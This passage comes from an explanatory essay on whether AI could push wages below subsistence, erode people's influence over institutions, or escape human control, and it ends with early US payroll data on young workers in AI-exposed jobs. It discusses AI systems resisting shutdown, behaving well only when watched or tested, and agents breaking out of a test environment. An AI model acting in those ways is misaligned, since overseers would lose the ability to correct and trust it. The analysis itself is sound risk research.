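| $0.50 | $5 | 100 + 3,500 | $5 | $36,000 | 1.4% |

When computing costs $8 a unit, an hour of machine work costs $80 and adds about $30 of output, so nobody buys it. At 50 cents a unit, the same hour costs $5. Businesses add machines until one more hour of work is worth only $5, and they won't pay a person more than that. Output has risen sixfold and is now thirty times what the townspeople need to live on, but nearly all of it goes to the owners of the land and the computers. Anyone with only a wage can't afford to live.

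The result depends heavily on the amount of land being fixed. If the town could add land as fast as it added machines, an extra hour of work would be worth as much as before. Barnett (2025) makes a similar argument with a similar equation in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He expects AGI systems to multiply much faster than railways or factories, and neither people nor machines can make more land. Better technology could outweigh these shortages for many years, but he doubts it can do so forever. If productivity grew just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

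Barnett also explains why wages could stay below subsistence. When only people worked, wages that low led to starvation, and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. Machines that need less energy than a person could keep working for less than a person can live on, so wages would no longer have to recover. He guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. His argument from physical limits supports the general prediction of falling wages much better than it supports either date, because he believes those limits are still far away.

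### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists reply with comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. People have a comparative advantage in the work they can do while giving up the least other work. Someone can be worse than a machine at everything and still have a comparative advantage in something. Smith illustrates this with an AI system that is better than people at medicine and better still at engineering. The table uses his figures, except for the doctor's $50 of engineering, which is invented.

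| | Value of medicine | Value of engineering | Engineering given up per $1 of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| One hour of a doctor's time | $200 | $50 | $0.25 |

If there is one computer and one doctor, they produce $2,200 when the computer does engineering and the doctor sees patients. Swapping them produces only $1,050, so the doctor keeps her job even though the computer is five times better at it.

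The same numbers put a ceiling on her pay. A fifth of a unit of computing could replace an hour of her work, so c is 0.2. A unit earns $2,000 in engineering, so the ceiling is $400 an hour, which is above her $200. But suppose companies build so much computing that one more unit earns only $50 wherever they use it. The ceiling falls to $10 an hour. She is still relatively better at medicine than at engineering, and a clinic still gains by hiring her for $9. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade of this kind remains worthwhile, but, as Barnett says, it is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

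Smith replies that no amount of computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society has more to spend on computing's best uses, which keeps raising the value given up when computing is used for anything else. That could happen, but it depends on demand for those best uses continuing to grow. The price of computing depends on the value the last unit adds, so if the valuable uses have all the computing they need, the price falls.

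He is also more careful than his title suggests. He says comparative advantage protects pay if something limits AI that doesn't limit people. A shortage of chips would meet this condition, but a shortage of energy or land would not, because people need both and AI's owners might outbid them. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either. With that condition added, he and Barnett mainly disagree about how likely the shortages are.

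### Two models of an economy with AGI

The town example leaves out investment and treats all work as alike. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes investment and breaks work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs for each. Adding numbers is near the bottom, while walking on uneven ground is much higher, although people find it easy. Machines can do every task up to a certain line in the ranking, and the line moves up exponentially. The tasks also depend on one another, so doing more of one is of limited use without more of the others, much as a car factory gains little from extra wheels without extra engines.

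In this model automation affects pay in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. But it also pushes displaced workers into that work, which makes them less scarce. Workers earn more than an equivalent amount of capital as long as

K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

where K is the stock of capital (machines, computers and buildings), L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If K and L are equal, workers lose this advantage when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital, they keep it until about 91 percent. In the paper's example of the second case, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that automation is harmless, because in this model they rise until shortly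 before the collapse.

Investment can postpone or prevent the collapse, since more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If there is always some harder task that machines can't do yet, then with the values they chose, wages grow forever as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. Wages grow fastest when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year. Automation faster than that starts to hurt workers, and slower automation also holds back their wages because it leaves fewer uses for capital.

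If the ranking does have a top, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh think it might have one, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. They model machines reaching the top in five years and in 20, the range Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. Their starting values imply that pay falls to a little over a third of its initial level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year.

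In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI makes it possible to do all valuable work with computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives energy, food and science as likely examples. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and academic economics. He concludes that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing it would use.

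Output then grows with computing, while each person's wage levels off at or below the price of the computing that would replace them. If computing grows a thousandfold and pay stays the same, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo adds that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in this future "we would not be missed". Fortune (2026) reported a more hopeful point from the paper, that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo calls that only a possibility. Even then, wages would not keep rising, because a business would replace a worker as soon as the wage exceeded the cost of the machine.

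Restrepo also has a result that seems to contradict the whole worry. He proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, work in the old way and earn their old wages. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would need land and energy too, and they would have to outbid the owners of machines for them, so the proof fails in the invented town. (Restrepo thinks AGI would also help to expand the supply of both.)

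His proof also starts from an economy in which computers do no work, unlike the economy of 2026. Korinek and Suh get a similar result if the technology in their model stays the same. Wages are then the same when machines can do everything as when they can do nothing, but they are higher in between, and the painful fall is from that higher level. Because his proof is about total pay, some people can lose badly even when it holds.

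| Model and case | Main assumption | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | There are always harder tasks, and machines take over 1% of those left each year | Grow with output, about 2% a year | Falls slightly |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 20 years | Human tasks have a maximum difficulty | Rise slightly, then collapse | Heads towards zero |
| Korinek and Suh, sudden burst | Machines take many tasks quickly, but hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Falls, then steadies |
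| Korinek and Suh, fixed resource | As in business as usual, but 10% of income goes to something like land or minerals | Peak after about 10 years, then fall | Falls |
| Restrepo | AGI can do all work, and computing grows without limit | Level off at or below the cost of replacement | Heads towards zero |

The fixed resource ruins the outcome for workers even in the business-as-usual case, in which machines never learn to do everything. But Korinek and Suh find that if AI speeds up technological progress enough, wages can start rising again after a collapse, although they expect fixed resources to limit this eventually. Neither paper shows which of these assumptions is true.

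Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. But his conclusions depend on the premises he states, and readers can check the algebra regardless of that role.

### People and horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, a comparison that *Learning (more) from horse employment history* traces to 1966. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used horses and tractors to show how peculiar it is to measure productivity as output per worker. On a farm that is switching to tractors, the harvest per horse keeps rising until the last horse leaves. High output per worker is therefore little evidence that employers will keep needing workers. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that the role of people in production "will decrease just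 as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased".

American unemployment had just passed 10 percent, but it soon fell, and most economists now dismiss the comparison between workers and horses. The history of horses weakens their case more than they admit, because horses had also survived several new technologies, and in 1900 it would have been correct to say that machines had always made more work for them. A horse could pull about 50 times as much towing a canal boat as it could in a cart, yet the demand for horses held steady or grew. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one by 1833, but they also created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

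Then engines became good enough to do nearly everything a horse could. By 1960 the United States had 85 percent fewer horses than at the peak. The change was slow, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. But the horse's acre frees the tractor to haul only 10 ton-miles, and if those earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that didn't save the horses' jobs. They also needed stables and human attention, and Smith thinks the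 cost of urban land and people's time put horses out of work.

Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that the comparison with horses was one of the most common replies to his argument that AGI would not make labour worthless. The comparison shows that a worker can survive many narrow substitutes and still lose out to a general one. It is less convincing as a forecast of how people would live, because horses owned nothing, couldn't vote and weren't the customers.

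Unlike horses, people can own assets that support them if their work loses its value, such as savings, a house or a pension fund that holds shares in AI companies. The same ceiling applies to their wages, but a low wage doesn't have to make them poor. But the many people who own very little would have little protection.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, voters can tax or restrict AI, and Smith expects governments to step in before AI's owners price people out of food. Votes might not count for much once governments no longer needed workers, but that is a question about loss of influence.

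Businesses need customers, but that doesn't force them to keep paying human workers. No single employer gains by paying staff who will spend most of their money elsewhere, and the owners of machines can do the spending instead, on mansions or more machines. Unlike the horses that machines replaced on farms, however, people can choose who does the work they pay for. Parents, for example, can insist on a human teacher.

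### Objections and replies

Most objections to the argument are claims about c or r. People who believe that some tasks will stay hard to automate are saying that c is infinite for those tasks, so no ceiling exists. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages recover or never fall if enough such tasks remain. When workers in the model differ in skill, though, the benefit goes to those who can do the hardest tasks. This group shrinks and earns more and more, while everyone else's pay collapses. The tasks that are hardest for machines may also not be the ones people admire. If Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, research mathematics is less protected from automation than it looked.

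Other people expect customers to want services from humans whatever machines can do. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch, discusses the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic", and suggest priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

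Restrepo doubts that the preference would last if machines became much better than people. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman diagnostic system because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for a wedding singer. Competition among people is a more serious problem. Everyone who lost a job elsewhere could try to become a singer or a hairdresser, so pay would depend on demand for human services from people who still had money. Horses still have jobs, such as racing and giving pony rides, but those jobs employ few of them.

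Scarce computing would keep r high. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that people stay in work because they are limited by time, while AI is limited by computing. Restrepo's estimates suggest that computing is still scarce. He puts the world's capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which makes all computers together equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. This comparison is crude, since a machine doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to do a task such as answering an email. But high prices encourage companies to build more computers. Korinek and Suh find that when a burst of progress makes many tasks automatable at once, people keep doing them at first because there are too few computers. Wages then fall as companies add computers, and recover only after machines have completely taken over those tasks, and only if other work remains.

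Firms have to reorganise before they can use AI well, which delays its long-run effects. Korinek and Suh count that reorganisation as a kind of capital that takes time to build. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030 and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while other workers' pay grows faster. That would hurt a lot of office workers, but their pay would not collapse.

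Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year case, a planner who cares only about wages starts to hold automation back after year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first but eventually loses almost everything it could have produced. A country that did this alone might struggle to keep up with its rivals.

If wages collapse, redistribution could replace them with other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off, because people also earn income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this being true. The arithmetic supports them, at least in the invented town, whose people need $1,200 a day and earn $500 in wages. A tax of about 2 percent of output would cover the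 other $700.

So rich an economy could easily support people without wages, provided the owners of machines and land didn't bid up the price of food and housing too far. Governments would still have to collect the tax, because people who own no shares would have no dividends to live on. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing the income from it. Either would work better if people secured their right to the money while employers still needed them, because strikes lose most of their force once machines can do the work.

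## The arguments that people could lose influence or control

Governments, like employers, need people. They need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some researchers think this need protects ordinary people at least as much as votes and laws do. If they are right, a universal income might not last, because the people living on it would have little power to defend it. Other researchers are more worried that AI systems will successfully resist correction.

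### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain in six claims how people could lose influence without any sudden catastrophe. The claims reduce to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will supply more and more of what they need, and competition will push them to use it.
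3. As they need people less they will serve people less, and votes, laws and consumer spending won't make up the difference.
4. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a weakening in one speeds up the others.
5. Therefore people could permanently lose the ability to steer their institutions, and in the end even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. The economic models already give some reason to believe premise 2, and hardly anyone denies that firms treat workers better when they can't replace them. But people also have votes, courts and property, and the argument fails if these would work equally well for people nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues think they would not, because each depends on human cooperation somewhere. For example, an election binds a president only if officials, judges and police officers act on the result.

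Soldiers are the clearest example. A government can't badly mistreat the families its soldiers come from, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove both limits, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Similarly, a government that relies on taxing workers' incomes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, but it loses that reason if most of its revenue comes from AI companies.

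Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy and that about 60 percent of output goes to labour. If the price of computing came to limit wages, more of the spending would come from the owners of AI, or from AI systems buying on a firm's behalf, and businesses would shift production toward what those buyers purchase. People might still be rich by today's standards while losing influence, or they might no longer be able to afford land and energy. Owning shares may not protect them enough. English landowners started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to manufacturers.

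The argument about culture is harder to test. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them. The text entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people spread Sydney because it fascinated them, so the case doesn't show that an idea can survive without human help.

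Institutions could also become too complicated for people to understand. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI to deal with any public office, much as they need a lawyer in court today, and officials would need more AI to check the system. Kulveit and colleagues compared people in an economy like this to "cattle in an industrial farm" well over a year before Harari told Czech viewers that they were the cows of the future. No taxpayer understands the whole tax code even now, but taxpayers are protected because an expert can explain a particular decision and a judge can overturn it. The argument holds only if these experts and judges disappear, or depend so heavily on machines that they can no longer disagree with them.

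Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, only moves the problem. The government could withhold payments from people who live on them, and those people would have no taxes to withhold in return. They also give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking, so the influence that institutions have on each other can also correct harm.

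People could go extinct if they lost the resources they need to live. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, puts the chance of extinction in roughly this way at 50 percent. In most of the cases he imagines, the last people die between 2040 and 2050. His estimate doesn't come from a model, and for his timeline to be right, all the premises would have to hold within about 25 years.

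### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future economy that runs on AI to countries whose governments already live on money that their citizens don't earn, such as oil revenue. They say powerful organisations look after people because people make them money or can threaten their hold on power. A ruler with oil wells needs a road to the port, but he gains little revenue from better schools.

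Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently resource-rich autocracies can treat their people. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one man had ruled each country since the 1970s. According to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats pay for welfare when they have reason to fear a revolt. On this account, oil gave both rulers the means to neglect their people, but only Equatorial Guinea's ruler could do so without risking a revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to make neglect safer for rulers everywhere, through surveillance and cheap armed drones.

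Norway did much better than either. Oil supplies about 30 percent of its government's revenue, and its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for established democracies and weakens premise 3. Still, Norway needed its citizens to work on the rigs, teach in the schools and serve in the army, so its experience doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people for anything.

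AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because it wouldn't run out and it could replace the workers whom oil states still need. But scholars disagree about whether oil causes bad government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. If oil and bad government merely tend to occur together, we can't learn much about AI from the comparison.

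Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when government revenue starts to look more like an oil state's, which can be measured. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A shift toward the oil-state pattern would be evidence for premise 2, but someone would still have to show that governments had begun to neglect people as a result.

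### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, people lose power with hardly any organised resistance. He thinks history makes this unlikely, and points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

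Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that a country that holds AI back may fall behind one that doesn't, and that businesses will try harder to get around a restriction the more money it costs them. The machine-breakers lost too, though most of them had no vote, unlike the office workers of 2026. Resistance has its best chance while employers and governments still need people, so a long transition would favour Jedlička's view and a short one would favour that of Kulveit and colleagues. Even so, Jedlička expects serious social conflict, perhaps before the AI that people fear has arrived.

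### Systems that resist correction

AI systems could also escape control in a world where institutions still needed people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the usual argument in five steps. With Hinton's recent remarks taken into account, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers are building AI systems that pursue goals over long tasks, and will continue until these systems are far more capable than people.
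2. Training rewards behaviour without fixing the aims behind it, so a system may have aims that nobody intended.
3. Staying switched on, keeping its aims and gaining resources would help a system to achieve almost anything, so a capable one will tend to adopt these as subgoals.
4. A sufficiently capable system would defeat attempts to correct it, and self-improvement could take it to that point before people had put its aims right.
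5. Therefore people could permanently lose control of AI, and might not survive.

Older versions of this argument often used the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The danger was that a machine would take a badly worded request just as literally. That danger is less convincing with today's language models, because they usually understand what a request means. According to Ma, Hinton worries that their "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", not people's well-being.

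A subgoal such as avoiding shutdown can arise from ordinary training. Suppose training rewards an agent only for keeping a company's website online. The agent succeeds 95 percent of the time if it stays on and never if someone switches it off, so any plan that makes a shutdown less likely scores better. Developers can also reward it for accepting a shutdown, but it might then learn to accept one only when it expects somebody to be watching.

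Some versions of the argument claim too much. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk, finds 12 speakers who argue that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. They argue partly that most possible goals have no place for humans. That may be true of goals picked at random, but developers train models on human writing and judgements, which must make some aims much more likely than others. Amodei made a related criticism in January when he warned against mistaking a vague argument about power-seeking for a proof. Neither point refutes premise 3, though, because a single powerful system with a bad aim might be enough.

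The argument depends most on premise 4. Software has always had faults, and people find and fix them, so a bad aim becomes a catastrophe only if nobody can correct it in time. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear this outcome generally believe that switching on an unaligned superintelligence is irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals afterwards.

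*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the race between AI and its overseers as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the relevant capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap between them, G, widens whenever AI improves faster than control does. Nobody can calculate G, because neither quantity has a unit. A widening gap doesn't prove that disaster is coming, since control may still be good enough. An AI system that isn't better than people at everything can still be hard to control if it runs in millions of copies or makes important decisions.

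### How fast improvement could compound

Premise 4 is much more plausible if AI improves very quickly once AI systems do the research. The mathematician Irving John Good described this possibility in 1965, and people now call it an intelligence explosion. A simple model shows what the dispute is about. Suppose that research goes twice as fast whenever AI becomes twice as capable, but that each doubling takes more research than the one before, by a factor d. Then

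time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ 2

If d is less than 2, the doublings come faster and faster. If d is more than 2, they slow down, even though machines are doing all the research. The figures below are invented and assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Growth in research needed (d) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
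| 1.5 | 9 months | Under 1 month | Almost 4 years |
| 2.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 | 15 months | More than 7 years | 33 years |

Over ten doublings, which would make AI about a thousand times as capable, a modest difference in d determines whether an upheaval happens within four years or takes a generation. Past progress is a poor guide to d because developers were adding researchers, computing power and data at the same time.

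The model also assumes that smarter AI speeds up every part of research, but experiments would still take time. If experiments take up a fifth of a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times as fast. Better researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments, which would raise that limit. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit five years of progress into one, which would be hard for a regulator to keep up with.

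Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. In a guide published in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a better drug designed by AI would still have to go through clinical trials. They also wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That judgement looks doubtful now, because a year later Amodei said that AI systems' help in building their successors was the main reason for faster progress. However, he isn't a neutral source, and AI systems can help with this work without being able to do all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about outside obstacles, but slow clinical trials would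 do little to stop a system that can cause harm through computer networks.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will have small effects. They object that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

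In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that an invention affects society only after a long series of steps, and that people can intervene at each one. The steps are the method (such as a language model), the product built on it, early use by individuals, and the slower adaptation of everyone else. The publisher O'Reilly cites Altman's figures on ChatGPT as an example. Fewer than 1 percent of free users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users were using its reasoning models on a given day, although the models had been available for months. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. So adoption can be slow, but a change in the product can remove an obstacle very quickly.

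They say people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A bank doesn't need to make every clerk honest, because it can limit withdrawals, keep records and require a second signature. Developers could similarly give an AI agent very little access and keep a log it can't edit.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so gradual effects don't show that it resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but the agents that recently attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment. The attack makes it harder to believe that control is easy, though it doesn't prove that control without alignment is impossible, because OpenAI's safeguards may simply have been poor.

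Kulveit and colleagues assume that organisations will rebuild themselves around AI gradually, needing fewer people as they do, so slow adoption is hardly an objection to their argument about influence. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a gradual change gives voters and lawmakers plenty of time to alter the result. They also point out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like", was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. That should make readers cautious about any detailed prediction of how AI will change institutions, including the prediction that it will change them as earlier technologies did.

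### Aircraft and hammers

In New Delhi in October 2026, Ng compared AI to aviation. Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, he said, but engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and AI is "in the middle of that process". NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he described the attack on Hugging Face as a set of engineering problems.

Aviation did improve in this way, but humanity survived every crash, and engineers could learn from it. Swoboda and colleagues say that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligent system. Aeroplanes also don't have subgoals. An inspector can find a crack in a wing, but tests could miss the faults of an AI system that had learned to behave well only while being tested.

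Ng could reply that faults usually show up first in weaker systems, when people can still survive them. He could cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example, since he credits OpenAI with taking security much more seriously after it. His method works as long as people can see the failures, survive them, and count on later systems to fail in similar ways. Premise 4 says, in effect, that one day this will no longer be true. Nobody has shown that this must happen, or when it would.

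Flying became safe through oversight as well as engineering. Governments certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, independent investigators examine accidents, and regulators can ground every plane of the same type. Anyone who accepts Ng's comparison has a reason to want similar oversight for AI, as Hinton does. Ng is wary of this because he thinks some companies encourage fear so that regulators will block cheaper, freely available models. If he is right, that is a reason to write the rules as carefully as aviation's.

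He also said that nobody blames a hammer for a dent in the wall, and that a company shouldn't escape responsibility by saying "my rogue AI did it". Holding companies liable makes sense for ordinary accidents, because a company that has to pay for the damage will take more care. It is less useful against extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce the liability.

### Human failings and chances to intervene

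Ng's hammer analogy is close to what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. That argument's premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or lack of foresight. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and people have good reasons to reduce them anyway. The argument's conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers.

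Swoboda and colleagues ask what counts as a failing. Several research groups might each publish careful, harmless work that becomes dangerous only in combination. A defender can say that failing to coordinate is also a failing, but then every technological disaster is a human failing by definition, and no one can use the premise to decide what to do. Finding out whether careless testing or a greedy board was the more dangerous failing would also require studying how an AI system might escape. Some failings may be too hard to fix. Hinton and LeCun, for example, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

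Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require anyone to be especially careless or greedy. A manager who keeps her staff while her rivals automate may lose the business, and an official who refuses to use AI may leave his country weaker than its neighbours, so even conscientious people in these jobs might adopt AI.

Another objection is that people would lose control only after a series of bad decisions. They would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the energy and chips it runs on, automate the economy, let it have weapons, and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argue that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

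If people had an even chance of stopping a danger at each of those five points, and the chances were independent, only one danger in 32 would get past all five. But the chances probably aren't independent. A commercial race, or a system that hides its aims, could make people fail at all five points.

Swoboda and colleagues think people would have very little chance of keeping control once a superintelligence exists. They say it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to many places, and become so entangled with the power grid that shutting it down would do great harm. Some of this follows too easily from defining a superintelligence as a system that can do almost anything, since such a system would get past almost any safeguard. Breaking into a bank's computers is also a much smaller task than running a chip factory without human workers, so Richards'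 point about dependence has some force until robots can do that work.

That leaves the decision not to build it, which requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic because no frontier developer joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.) *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model from 2026, gives a possible reason. In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when the industry's resources are split among more firms. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and could still suffer if a rival's system caused a disaster.

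The refusal to slow down in 2023 may not be final, since Amodei, Altman and Musk have all endorsed a slower pace. But people may never face such a clear choice about losing influence. A bank that automates its loans, a ministry that drafts regulations with AI and a family that hires a robot carer can each be acting sensibly, and none of them is deciding to give AI control of society.

### Why solving alignment would not be enough

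People could lose their influence even if developers solved alignment completely, so that every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. The argument about influence doesn't depend on machines disobeying. Alignment might even speed up the loss, since firms would hand more work to AI that they could trust. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to like AI officials that build no power base and never challenge authority out of personal conviction. An AI aligned with a ruler would shoot protesters if he wanted it to, even where a human soldier might refuse.

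"Gradual Disempowerment" says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing people from gradually losing influence to AI. It suggests measuring AI's share of the economy and the complexity of legislation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. It expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

Some people who fear loss of control think it would happen before people could slowly lose influence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, which makes it hard to worry about jobs. The argument assumes that people can't control a capable system whose aims they haven't fixed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they can, the slow loss of influence remains possible, so anyone reassured by their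 account of control has more reason to worry about influence.

The remedies can also conflict. A government could reduce the risk of losing control by confining powerful AI to a few closely watched laboratories, but whoever ran them would then need everyone else even less. Spreading the technology widely would share out the power, but it would also create more systems that no one could switch off and leave more owners competing to replace people. The two dangers are also hard to treat separately, because a society that relied on AI for its electricity, food and courts might keep the legal right to switch it off but be unable to do so without losing those services.

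## What jobs data and AI incidents show so far

No country depends on AI that heavily yet, but if any of the four readings is coming true, there should be some evidence by now. Redundancy should show up first in the occupations whose work AI does best. Unequal access should show up in figures on who uses AI, and loss of influence in official decisions that people can't get reversed. The two early signs of loss of control are AI systems that get around their developers' limits and AI systems that do more of the research needed to build their successors.

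### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks. They compared the two most exposed groups, which include software development and customer support, with the other three.

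Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, so the shortfall is 19 percent. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs have disappeared.

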